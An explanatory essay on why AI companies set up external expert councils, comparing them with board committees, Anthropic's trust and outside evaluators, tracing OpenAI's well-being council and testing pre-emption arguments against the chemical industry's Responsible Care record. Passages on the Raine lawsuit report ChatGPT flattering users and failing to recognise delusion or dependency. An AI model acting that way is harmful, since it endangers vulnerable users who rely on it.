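# Why AI companies set up external expert councils, and what the councils change

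## What an external expert council is, and what it is not

An external expert council is a standing group of people from outside a company who advise it on a subject they know well but cannot make decisions for it. Companies in many industries have such groups, often called "advisory boards" or "expert panels". At AI companies, they tend to advise on safety, ethics or how a product affects its users' well-being. In October 2025, for instance, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced a council on well-being made up mostly of academics who study technology and mental health.

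Three features define a council. Its members are outsiders who work at universities, hospitals or charities and do not report to the company's managers. The company picks them for their expertise, whereas people in a users' forum speak from experience of the product, and people in board seats for workers or investors speak for a group with a stake. Council members also advise the company without holding decision rights, meaning the power to make decisions the company must follow. It also matters, though less, that a council is a standing body. OpenAI informally consulted many of its later council members before the council existed, and that looser arrangement was not a council.

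A group's name doesn't show whether it is an external expert council. Google DeepMind named a committee of its own staff the Responsibility and Safety Council. Meta's Oversight Board is made up of outsiders, but it also falls outside the definition because its rulings on individual Facebook and Instagram posts bind the company.

### What "advisory" means in practice

OpenAI stated the third feature in its announcement, *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025): "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." OpenAI thereby accepts blame if a product hurts someone and cannot later point to the council. It also keeps the power to decide, since no objection from the council can stop a release.

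In the same announcement, OpenAI describes consulting individual experts when it built parental controls for ChatGPT. It asked them which controls to build first and how to notify parents if a teenager seemed to be in distress. OpenAI reports that their feedback shaped the tone of the messages. This was real advice on a serious matter, but OpenAI picked the questions, chose the experts, decided what to do with their answers and wrote the only account of the exchange. The company promised to share what comes out of the work, but did not commit to publishing the advice or explaining its decisions when it rejects advice.

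The same is true of any company that only asks for advice, not just OpenAI, and company law reinforces this.

### Why advisers do not carry directors' duties

A company's board of directors chooses the chief executive and oversees the business. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced its own unusual governance scheme in 2023, it said that normally only stockholders can elect directors, remove them, or sue them for breaching their duties. These fiduciary duties include a duty of care, to inform oneself properly before deciding, and a duty of loyalty, to put the company's interests ahead of one's own.

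The law imposes these duties because directors hold power over other people's property. Advisers hold no such power, so this reason doesn't apply to them. Under British law, a person whose instructions the directors habitually follow counts as a "shadow director" and can owe a director's duties, but nobody becomes one merely by giving professional advice. A council member's obligations to the company come instead from any agreement the two have signed, which typically covers confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

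Shareholders will not normally sue a council member over a bad recommendation, but council members also have little formal power. A director of a company incorporated in Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, has a vote and a statutory right to inspect the company's books, and the chief executive cannot simply dismiss them. A council member has none of these powers or protections unless the company grants them. Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert whom the company selected with reasonable care, so a council's opinion may help a board defend a decision in court. The board is still free to ignore the council's next opinion.

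Some AI companies have widened what their directors must consider. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that this was not enough for its aims, because the form lets directors weigh the public's interests but does not make them answerable to the public. An external expert council does not make them answerable to the public either, because directors do not answer to their advisers.

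### The neighbouring bodies

Microsoft's Aether (AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research) is the usual example of an internal committee. Microsoft set it up to advise senior leadership, with working groups that included engineers and covered topics such as fairness, reliability and how people work with AI systems. Like an external council, Aether has no decision rights, but its members are employees. Employees can find things out more easily than outsiders because they know whom to ask. However, they depend on the company for their salaries, and management can reassign them or close the committee.

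**Committees of the board.** When OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee began in 2024, it made recommendations, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, was a member. Fortune (2024) reported that in September Altman left, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University became chair, and the committee gained authority to supervise safety evaluations and delay launches until safety concerns were addressed. The important change was in the committee's authority, since much the same sort of expert could have served on it before and after.

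The committee's legal footing has since become firmer. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised as a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and reached agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. According to Fortune (2025), the California agreement has Kolter sit on the nonprofit's board but not the for-profit's, though he may attend all of the for-profit board's meetings and see the information it receives about AI safety decisions. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation described the committee as part of the Foundation's board, governing safety and security practices across all of OpenAI. Its members can therefore be outside experts by background and still have legal duties as directors, which council members do not have.

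Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust comes closest to being a council. Its trustees are outsiders with backgrounds in fields such as national security and global health. They hold no equity, and they advise the board and the company's leadership on critical decisions, according to Anthropic's announcement that Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, had joined. Unlike a council, the trust also holds a single "Class T" share of stock. The share gives no claim on profits, but according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, it lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the board's directors.

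*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by lawyers who helped design the arrangement, lists further rights of the trustees. They receive advance notice of certain major actions and may request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. The company chose the first trustees, and the trustees now choose their successors after consulting it.

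The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*) and would have to work through the directors it elects. In early October 2026 it was entitled to fill four of seven board seats but had left one of them empty since a resignation in May (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). The directors it had elected therefore held three of the six filled seats, and the chief executive could break a tie. Later that month the trust had four trustees and one vacancy (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who had been a trustee earlier in the year, had gone to work for Anthropic (Pho, 2026, *Who is Tino Cuéllar*).

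Others can also overrule the trust. The original design let a large enough supermajority of stockholders amend it without the trustees' consent. Under the 2026 filing, a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders is to receive a single share just before the public offering closes, carrying 50.1% of the vote on most matters other than the trust's own directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the filing, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can override the trust. The trust still has much more power than any council.

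**Outside evaluators** test AI models, for example for abilities that would help someone build a weapon. Some are private nonprofits that work by agreement with the developer. Others belong to governments, like the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce. Evaluators report findings about a particular model, while a council gives its opinion on what the company should do. Evaluators also need access to the model, but a council can work without it.

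Panels appointed by governments are not company councils. For example, the European Commission selects the experts on the European Union's scientific panel on AI. They may be the same kind of professors a company would invite, but they advise regulators, who can enforce their advice. Data monitoring committees, the outside panels that review a clinical trial's results while it runs, are a mixed case because the trial's sponsor appoints them, but regulators often expect it to.

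Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems act as their designers intend, has held posts at three of these bodies. He brought similar expertise to each, but his powers differed. He was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, where he could help choose directors. He then evaluated frontier models for the US government and could report on what a model was able to do. In 2026 he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee, where he has a say in whether a launch goes ahead. (He kept a role at CAISI, where he recuses himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations.) On an external expert council, he could only have offered an opinion.

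| Body | Who appoints | Who pays | What it may see | What it may publish | What binds the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External expert council (OpenAI's well-being council) | The company | The company, if anyone | What the company shows it | What its agreement with the company allows | Nothing |
| Internal committee (Aether) | Management | The company, through salaries | Internal information, largely through colleagues | What management clears | Nothing, unless management adopts the advice |
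| Board committee (OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee) | The OpenAI Foundation's board | The organisation, where directors are paid | Safety information, including what reaches the for-profit board | What the board agrees to release | The committee's decisions, including a delay to a launch |
| Trust (Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust) | Sitting trustees, after consulting the company | Fees for time and service, no equity | What it reasonably requests, with exceptions | No known duty to publish; its founding agreement was not public in early October 2026 | Its choice of a majority of directors |
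| Outside evaluator (private groups, CAISI) | The company by agreement, or a government | The company, donors or taxpayers | The model, plus whatever the agreement covers | What the agreement or the agency allows | Nothing, unless a law or the company's own policy makes release depend on the test |
| Government panel (the EU's scientific panel) | A public authority | Taxpayers | What the authority may lawfully obtain | What the law and the authority allow | The authority's decisions, which may follow the panel's advice |

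By default, the company controls nearly every cell in the council's row, but it can give up some of that control. It could promise to publish the council's recommendations, to fix members' terms so that it cannot drop a critic, or to answer each recommendation in writing. The group would still be a council, because none of those promises lets the members decide anything. Councils that look the same in a press release can differ a good deal on these points.

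### Why companies stop short of handing over decisions

Besides disliking scrutiny, companies have reason to prefer a council that only advises, because an independent board can damage the company and be hard to remove. Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker, kept an independent board after Unilever bought it. The board's conduct was costly to Unilever, as several US states sold pension holdings worth almost $1 billion in total. A law professor told Fortune (2026) that this was "an ill-considered arrangement" because the board's members could do what they liked, whatever the damage to Unilever, and Unilever could not easily remove them.

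OpenAI's history points to a different weakness. Before the 2025 reorganisation its nonprofit directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explains, so they were freer than most boards to put safety first. In November 2023 they dismissed Altman. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor. Altman returned five days later, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, but they could not make the decision last because staff and investors could walk away and the directors could not run the company without them.

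A council has no formal power, so it has to work through persuasion, its members' reputations, or the trouble they could cause by resigning in public. The table can therefore show how little a council may demand, but not how much it achieves. That depends on whether the company decides anything differently because the council exists, and whether the law turns out differently because legislators and regulators see the council as a reason to hold back or as a model to write into their rules.

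## Why companies create councils

A company that sets up a council but keeps every decision for itself may do so because it lacks some kind of knowledge, or because it needs to answer public anger after its product has hurt someone. It may also expect regulation, be preparing for lawsuits, face pressure from its own staff, or want access to customers or officials. Companies usually mention only the need for knowledge in public, so outsiders have to infer the other reasons from when a company creates its council, whom it appoints, what it asks them and what it publishes.

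### The signs each motive would leave

A company that lacks expertise would look for advisers while the product can still change. It would choose people who know things its staff don't and ask them fairly narrow questions. It would gain little from publicity, though it might publish technical findings.

Meta's advisory group of May 2024 fits this motive, although the expertise was commercial. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, chose Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe, Tobi Lütke of the online-shopping company Shopify, Nat Friedman, former head of the software platform GitHub, and Charlie Songhurst, an investor who had worked at Microsoft. According to The Star's *Meta’s Zuckerberg creates council to advise on AI products* (2024), they would meet Meta's managers from time to time, unpaid, to give guidance on AI and other technology. None of them specialized in harm to users,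 and Business Insider noted that Meta had disbanded its Responsible AI division six months earlier. Meta wanted advice on what to build and was fairly open about it. In a note to employees that Quartz quoted, Zuckerberg wrote of "new opportunities with AI and the metaverse". Meta may also have been getting to know people it would later want to bring into the company, since in 2025 Songhurst and Collison joined its board and Friedman took a senior job in its AI work.

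If a company wants a council for access to governments or customers, the members' former jobs matter more than their research. The company would pick former officials or people whom customers trust, ask them about partnerships, and announce the council alongside its contracts. Anthropic did all of this when it introduced its National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council on 27 August 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). The eleven members included two former senators, a former deputy director of the CIA and a former acting secretary of defense. One of the senators, Jon Tester, had chaired the subcommittee that oversees defense spending. Two members had run the agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons, one under Donald Trump and the other under Joe Biden, and two more had advised congressional leaders of opposite parties. This mix gives the company contacts whichever party holds power.

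Anthropic asked the members to help it find national security uses for its models and "deepen our public-private partnerships". It also mentioned industry standards, but in the same announcement it advertised a $200 million agreement with the Defense Department and an offer of Claude to all three branches of government for $1. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* interpreted the council as a way to secure a place in a lucrative market. That seems right to me but incomplete, because expertise counted too. Anthropic was already working with the nuclear agency on safeguards, and people who have run that agency know a great deal about what a model shouldn't reveal.

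If staff pressure led a company to create a council, the first signs would appear inside the company, as petitions, resignations or leaked messages. The council's task would match what employees had complained about, and some of them might help choose its members. The company might report back to staff without publishing anything. The nearest example is OpenAI's group of mathematics advisers. OpenAI wrote in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) that one of its unreleased models had solved more than 100 long-standing problems, faster than its own mathematicians expected, and that this led to internal discussions about how to prepare the field. The concern seems to have come partly from employees, but the discussions needn't have involved any pressure. OpenAI mentioned nothing similar in its account of the well-being council.

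Public anger usually calls for a fast and visible response, so the company would probably announce a council within weeks of the harm and choose members whom worried parents or patients would respect. The council's task would concern the harm, perhaps in broad terms, and the company might never publish anything more substantial about the council than its list of members.

A company expecting regulation would have a similar reason to hurry, but it would time its council around bills, hearings and inquiries. It would choose members known to officials, ask them questions close to the ones regulators were asking, and mention the council in its replies. It might only want good answers ready, or it might be attempting pre-emption, which means acting voluntarily to make a binding law less likely, later or milder. Economists have modelled pre-emption as a bargain that can benefit the company. The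 announcement date wouldn't show which aim the company had, but lobbying against the law at the same time would suggest pre-emption.

Defending against lawsuits is the hardest motive to see. A company with this motive would create its council after being sued, or after a competitor faced a similar suit, and would choose members whose credentials would impress a jury. It would ask them to review the safeguards in dispute. It would publish their support for its approach and very little of their criticism, because lawyers worry that the other side could use a written warning against the company.

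### How OpenAI's council came about

OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI is a harder case than Meta's or Anthropic's, because most of these motives fit something about it. The main events of 2025 were:

- **11 April:** Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT.
- **4 August:** In OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company admitted that its GPT-4o model had sometimes failed to recognise delusion or emotional dependency. It said it was convening an advisory group of experts in mental health, youth development and human-computer interaction.
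- **26 August:** Adam's parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman. On the same day, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve.
- **2 September:** OpenAI gave the council its name in OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), and promised parental controls within a month.
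- **11 September:** The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they test and monitor chatbots for harm to children and teenagers.
- **Mid-September:** O'Brien (2025), in *ChatGPT went from homework helper to confidant to ‘suicide coach’*, reported on parents' testimony to Congress about chatbots.
- **30 September:** Senator Cassidy (2025) and his colleague Josh Hawley sent Altman questions about protecting minors, with answers due on 15 October.
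- **Early October:** The council held its first in-person session.
- **13 October:** California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed AB 1064, a bill that would have required safeguards for minors who use companion chatbots.
- **14 October:** OpenAI announced the council's eight members. On the same day, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December.

Most news reports began the story in late August. Ammon News' *OpenAI forms expert council to bolster safety measures after FTC inquiry* linked the council to the inquiry in its headline, and EMARKETER's *Well-being meets Wild West*, a note by market analysts, called it a likely response to regulators and parents, made more urgent by the lawsuit. Neither mentions OpenAI's post of 4 August, which announced an advisory group covering the same three fields. That was three weeks before the Raines sued and more than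 five weeks before the FTC acted, so neither event can have given OpenAI the idea.

The 4 August post also lends some support to OpenAI's account of informal consultations before the council existed. But the company said only that they took place "earlier this year" and didn't say which members took part. The one example it gave, the advice on parental controls, dealt with narrow, practical questions, which suggests that the company wanted the answers.

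OpenAI's early start doesn't rule out outside pressure, because the company could have expected trouble. The law firm DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025) notes that FTC commissioner Melissa Holyoak had called for a study of companion chatbots before the agency opened one. In October 2024, a Florida mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's death. OpenAI also had reason to worry about its own product, having withdrawn an update earlier in 2025 that made ChatGPT too agreeable. Its August post discussed that mistake just before announcing the advisory group.

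After the lawsuit, OpenAI gave the council a name and a mission, widened its search to bring in more specialists in psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction, and publicly introduced its members. Outside pressure explains these steps better than it explains the first consultations.

### Whom OpenAI chose and whom it left out

Most of the eight study how technology affects the mind. David Bickham of Boston Children's Hospital studies young people's use of social media, and Mathilde Cerioli of the nonprofit everyone.AI studies how AI affects children's cognitive and emotional development. Munmun De Choudhury of Georgia Tech uses computing to study mental health online. Tracy Dennis-Tiwary, a psychologist at Hunter College, creates digital games for mental health, and David Mohr of Northwestern University researches technology for treating depression and anxiety. Robert Ross, a former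 paediatrician who ran a large Californian health foundation, had already served on the commission that advised OpenAI about its nonprofit.

Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council* also listed Stanford and Oxford among the members' institutions. The Stanford member was Sara Johansen, a psychiatrist who founded a digital mental health clinic, and the Oxford member was Andrew Przybylski, who studies how games and social media affect people. By June 2026, OpenAI's announcement named only the other six members and did not explain the change.

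The list included no specialist in suicide prevention. ICT&health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT* (2025), drawing on the technology site Ars Technica, called this striking after a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. Only a month before, more than forty experts had urged that such specialists be involved. If OpenAI had created the council to fill the gap the Raine case exposed, one would expect it to have chosen these specialists first.

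OpenAI could answer that it had this knowledge elsewhere. Its Global Physician Network, a pool of more than 250 doctors, included psychiatrists, and OpenAI said that clinicians in crisis intervention were helping to test ChatGPT. The council had the broader task of helping to define and measure well-being and thinking about how ChatGPT could improve people's lives. Dividing the work this way is reasonable, but it also kept the people most likely to object to the product off the council, which had the public profile. They might have made demands like those of The Jed Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity. Its *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry* demands that companies offer no emotionally responsive chatbot to anyone under 18, and calls for compulsory independent audits. A company that wanted advice on improving its product, but not on withdrawing part of it, might well prefer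 other experts. I don't think the omission proves that this was OpenAI's motive, since it never explained how it chose.

OpenAI kept looking for expertise. In August 2026 it announced, in *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI*, that it was working with the main professional body for American psychologists. The council may have left a gap, or the association's name may have carried more weight than those of eight individuals.

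Some critics thought OpenAI wasn't seeking knowledge at all. The psychiatrist Allen Frances (2025) accused the company of preferring "meaningless public relations gestures toward safety" to a safe product, because a safer chatbot would flatter users less and earn less money. This incentive is real, though OpenAI had it long before 2025. It can explain why a company might settle for a gesture, but it doesn't show that this council was one.

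### Did OpenAI expect regulation?

The council's task resembled the regulators' questions. The FTC (2025) asked how companies measure, monitor and reduce harm before and after release, especially for children. OpenAI wanted its council to help measure well-being and design future safeguards. But OpenAI had described that task nine days before the FTC issued its orders, so it didn't copy the task from the agency's questions. The FTC issued the orders under its power to conduct studies with no specific law enforcement purpose. OpenAI faced no immediate penalty, but it had to give the agency information that could later support new rules or a case.

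OpenAI named the council's members a day before the deadline set by Senators Cassidy and Hawley. Despite the timing, creating a council does not answer the questions in their letter, which were about age checks, human auditing, internal policies and the tracking of harmful incidents.

The Californian bill, AB 1064, gives the idea of pre-emption more support. OpenAI publicised the council on 2 September, while the bill was still pending. *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025), from the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, attributes the bill's veto to the technology industry's lobbying and accuses OpenAI of taking part. Bauer-Kahan wrote the bill, so this is an opponent's account. Even if it is accurate, OpenAI only named the council's members after the veto, when their names could no longer affect that bill, though they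 could still affect the next one.

OpenAI announced the council on 14 October, the same day Altman posted that the company could relax restrictions because it had reduced the serious mental health problems and had new tools. The timing also raises the suspicion that OpenAI wanted the council as cover for loosening its rules, but doesn't establish it. A company seeking cover probably wouldn't want reporters to mention the council alongside an announcement about erotica, as EMARKETER promptly did. The plan for an "adult mode" announced that day later became a separate dispute.

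### How a council could help or hurt in court

In a negligence case, the plaintiff has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. A council matters mainly as evidence of care. A company can tell the jury that it looked for risks, asked qualified outsiders and followed their advice before release. If its competitors also have councils, it can add that it followed the industry's custom. American courts accept custom as evidence but don't treat it as conclusive. The classic case, from 1932, concerned tugboats without working radios, and the court held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

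OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and Adam Raine died eleven months later. OpenAI's council first met in October 2025, so it can't serve as evidence that the company took care with him, unless some of the informal consultations happened early enough. The council could be more useful in cases about people harmed later. It might also help OpenAI argue against the court order the Raines want, which would require the company to add safeguards.

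The same records can hurt the company. Plaintiffs can demand relevant documents before trial, and ordinary product advice from outside experts isn't protected the way a lawyer's advice is. The family's complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025) shows how plaintiffs might use such documents. It alleges that executives knew GPT-4o's human-like manner, memory and flattery would endanger vulnerable users, and that people inside the company overrode recommendations to delay the launch. OpenAI disputes the family's case, and the allegations remain unproven. A council's letter warning of a danger would be strong evidence that the company knew of it. If the company ignored the letter, plaintiffs could also use it to seek punitive damages, which California allows when a defendant consciously disregards people's safety. A company that fears this has a reason to ask its council only vague questions or to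 keep the advice oral, which would make the council less useful.

Under Californian law, plaintiffs generally can't use a precaution that a company took after an accident to prove that it was negligent before, so OpenAI didn't admit negligence by founding a council. But California's supreme court decided in 1974 that this protection doesn't extend to strict product liability, which the Raines also claim. In a strict liability claim over a defective design, the jury judges the product, so the company can't defend itself by showing that it consulted experts carefully.

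The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reported that a Californian court was handling twelve ChatGPT cases together by June 2026. In four of them, other families argue that OpenAI broke the state's criminal law against deliberately helping someone to commit suicide. California presumes negligence when a defendant breaks a safety law, so the defendant has to show that it still behaved reasonably. A council's advice could matter to that defence, if it existed in time.

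OpenAI's legal defence has had little to do with consultation. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argued that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death because he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it and it had directed him to help more than 100 times. A council founded afterwards would not support either point. OpenAI did mention the council in its public messages about the litigation. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) credits the council with helping on a feature that alerts a trusted contact, then discusses the families' lawsuits against OpenAI. This is better evidence of how OpenAI used the council in 2026 than of why it founded one in 2025.

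### How much timing can prove

Anthropic announced its national security council the day after the Raines filed their lawsuit. The lawsuit probably did not prompt it, because the council's members and task have nothing to do with teenagers or mental health. The timing of a council is good evidence of motive only when its members and the questions it is given also fit that motive.

Timing is more useful for ruling out explanations than for confirming them. OpenAI announced its advisory group on 4 August, before the lawsuit and the FTC's orders, so these can't have prompted the plan, although fear of something like them could have. Timing is also little help in separating motives that share a cause. Deaths like Adam Raine's led to public anger, lawsuits, a hearing in Congress and demands for regulation, all within a few weeks, and each of these would be a reason to set up a council that autumn.

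People in the same company can also have different motives for creating a council. A product team may want help with the wording of an alert, while the policy team wants something to tell senators and the lawyers want evidence that the company took care. My best guess is that OpenAI first consulted experts largely because it needed their advice, and then turned those conversations into a named council with a public launch because of outside pressure. Dated records of the early consultations would test this guess, and the lawsuits might make some of them public.

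## Heading off regulation: how the argument works

A company that expects a new law can try to prevent it, try to shape it, or prepare to comply with it. Critics who call a council an attempt to "head off regulation" tend not to distinguish these aims, although each leads a company to behave differently.

A company that wants to prevent a law by adopting a voluntary measure has to do so before legislators vote, and it needs them to notice. It will say that the measure makes the bill unnecessary, lobby against the bill, and spend as little on the measure as it can get away with. Once the bill fails, the company no longer has that reason to keep the measure, so a council created for this purpose would probably meet less often afterwards.

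A company that wants to shape a law has accepted that some law will pass. It backs one bill over another or asks for changes to particular clauses. It also builds the sort of measure it would like legislators to copy, and publishes the details so that they can. It has reason to keep the measure going after the law passes.

A company that is only preparing for regulation reads the draft law and builds the age checks or incident records it would require, on the draft's timetable. It can do this without publicity and without supporting or opposing the law. A council would be an unusual choice for this work unless the law required one, though its members could help work out what a vague phrase like "reasonable safeguards" should mean in the product.

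Pre-emption means trying to prevent a law, or shaping it so that it comes later or is milder. It does not include preparing for a law. (American lawyers also use "preemption" in a different sense, for a federal law that overrides state laws.) A company can pursue several of these aims at once, for example by fighting one bill while preparing for another.

### A bargain between the company and the public

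The economic version of the argument comes from *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000). People who want a law must learn about the harm, form groups, raise money and persuade legislators. The paper treats this effort as a kind of "entry", like a new firm breaking into a market, and examines how a company could discourage it.

The company moves first and decides how far to restrain itself. The public then decides whether a law would improve on that restraint enough to justify the effort and expense of a campaign. A campaign may produce a binding rule that the company likes much less than its own measure. The company can foresee this, so it works out what a law would be worth to the public after subtracting the effort and expense of campaigning, and voluntarily offers slightly more so that the public doesn't campaign.

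The company keeps the public from pressing for regulation by making the public better off. It does more than it would have done without the threat of regulation, so pre-emption needn't be a trick. In ordinary models of market entry, by contrast, an established firm keeps a rival out by making the rival's prospects worse, for instance by threatening a price war.

Suppose a law would bring the public a benefit of 12 and cost the company 10, and a campaign for the law would cost 4. The company could instead adopt a voluntary measure that costs it 3 and brings the public a benefit of 9.

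| Outcome | Public | Company | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law and no measure | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Law | 12 − 4 = 8 | −10 | −2 |
| Real voluntary measure | 9 | −3 | 6 |
| Council whose advice the company ignores | 1, though the public believes it is 9 | −3 | −2 |

The public and the company both prefer the real measure to the law, because the public gains 1 and the company saves 7. Once the measure exists, a law would add only 3 to what the public has, which is less than the 4 it would cost to win.

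Any offer above 8 would have worked, and that threshold depends on how easily people can organise. If the campaign cost 10, the law would leave the public only 2, so the company could offer just over 2. If the campaign cost more than 12, nobody would run it and the company could offer nothing. Effective campaigners can therefore improve a company's conduct without getting a law passed, while harm to people who can't easily organise may go unaddressed.

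Now suppose the company offers a council and ignores its advice. The council is worth 1 to the public, but the public thinks it is worth 9 and accepts it. Compared with the law, the public loses 7 and the company gains 7, so the pretence creates no value overall. Compared with the real measure, the public loses 8, and the company gains only the difference in running costs, which is 2 if the empty council costs 1 to run and the real measure costs 3.

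The public may discover that the council was empty too late to act on it. Campaigning probably costs least just after a scandal, when reporters and legislators are paying attention. If the cost has risen above 11 by the time people find out, a campaign is no longer worth it, so the company only has to mislead them for a while. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a later model of how boycotts, self-regulation and government rules interact, the possibility of self-regulation saves on administration but causes harmful delay even without deception.

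Maxwell and colleagues tested their idea on companies' releases of toxic chemicals. Nobody can observe the threat of regulation directly, so they used membership of conservation groups as a stand-in, reasoning that more members make a law more likely. Companies cut their releases where membership grew. This is decent evidence that companies restrain themselves when people look able to organise, but weaker evidence that the restraint headed off any laws. Growing membership might also accompany angrier neighbours or fussier customers, who could push a company to clean up even if no law was likely.

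Toxic releases also suit the model unusually well because outsiders can measure them. The public can roughly judge the value of a voluntary cut in pollution, but not the value of a council's private advice.

### What Responsible Care achieved

The American chemical industry ran the best-studied programme of this kind, Responsible Care. The industry's trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, traces its origins to 1872, and its original purpose was to protect its members from harmful government regulation. It launched Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. In 1984, an accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of companies that had nothing to do with it. The share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

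Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes listed what companies should do but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, asked for "ongoing reduction" of waste without giving an amount, so a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress once a year and submitted the result, signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check it, and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

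King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, asked whether companies in the programme cleaned up faster than non-members. They used the toxic-release reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but these were large and owned about a third of the plants.

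Some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, so King and Lenox did not compare raw tonnage. They weighted 246 chemicals by how small a spill triggers an emergency report, which makes a pound of arsenic count as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally release each year, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that estimate. A company's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size.

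Companies that polluted heavily for their size and sector were more likely to join, as were companies in more polluting sectors. Large companies, well-known companies and those that concentrated on chemicals also joined more often. These companies had the most to lose from the industry's bad name, or the most to gain from its protection.

From 1990 to 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members relative to their branch of the industry. The gap was statistically significant in the main analysis, but not when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies. That stricter method relies only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox also compared how quickly companies cut their total weighted emissions before and after the programme began. Non-members sped up their cuts by about 11 percentage points a year and members by about 2, and this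 gap remained significant under the stricter method.

There are reasons for caution. The statistical models explained little of the variation between companies, because emissions tend to fall in jumps when a plant installs new equipment. Members may have reported their releases more carefully in 1990, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. The whole industry also cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so members were getting cleaner, but no more than companies that had promised nothing.

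King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outsiders' attention to non-members. If so, membership partly shielded the companies that most needed pressure. They compare this effect to a "smoke screen", because a common code makes careful and careless companies look alike. They add that after an accident, a company could cite its membership as evidence that it hadn't been negligent.

### Later studies

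Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, re-examined the question using 3,278 plants and data up to 2001. Their main worry was that companies choose whether to join. A simple comparison would make the programme look worse than it was if the companies that joined would have found it hard to cut pollution anyway, and better if they were already planning to clean up.

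To get around this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for things that would push a company to join without directly affecting the plant they were studying. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, illustrates the method with Dow Chemical. Local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might lead Dow to join Responsible Care, which would also bring in its Louisiana plant, though nothing had changed in Louisiana. The method fails if Dow's engineers carry what they learn in New Jersey to Louisiana. Even with this method, members' plants did no better than comparable plants outside the programme, and on several estimates they polluted more.

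The record on accidents is better. Between 1988 and 2001, membership seems to have prevented between 0.7 and 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, depending on how the estimate allows for companies' choice to join. One possible reason is that a company bears much of the cost of an explosion at its own plant, while it can often leave the cost of routine pollution to its neighbours. A voluntary code is more likely to work when it asks companies to do something that is already in their financial interest.

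The association responded to criticism. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a defender of the programme answered Lenox's findings by saying that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and now required outside verification of a security programme. From 2005, members had to be certified by an outside body. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King gives the research some credit for helping the programme achieve its promise. He argues that successful programmes have impartial checks and are backed by pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

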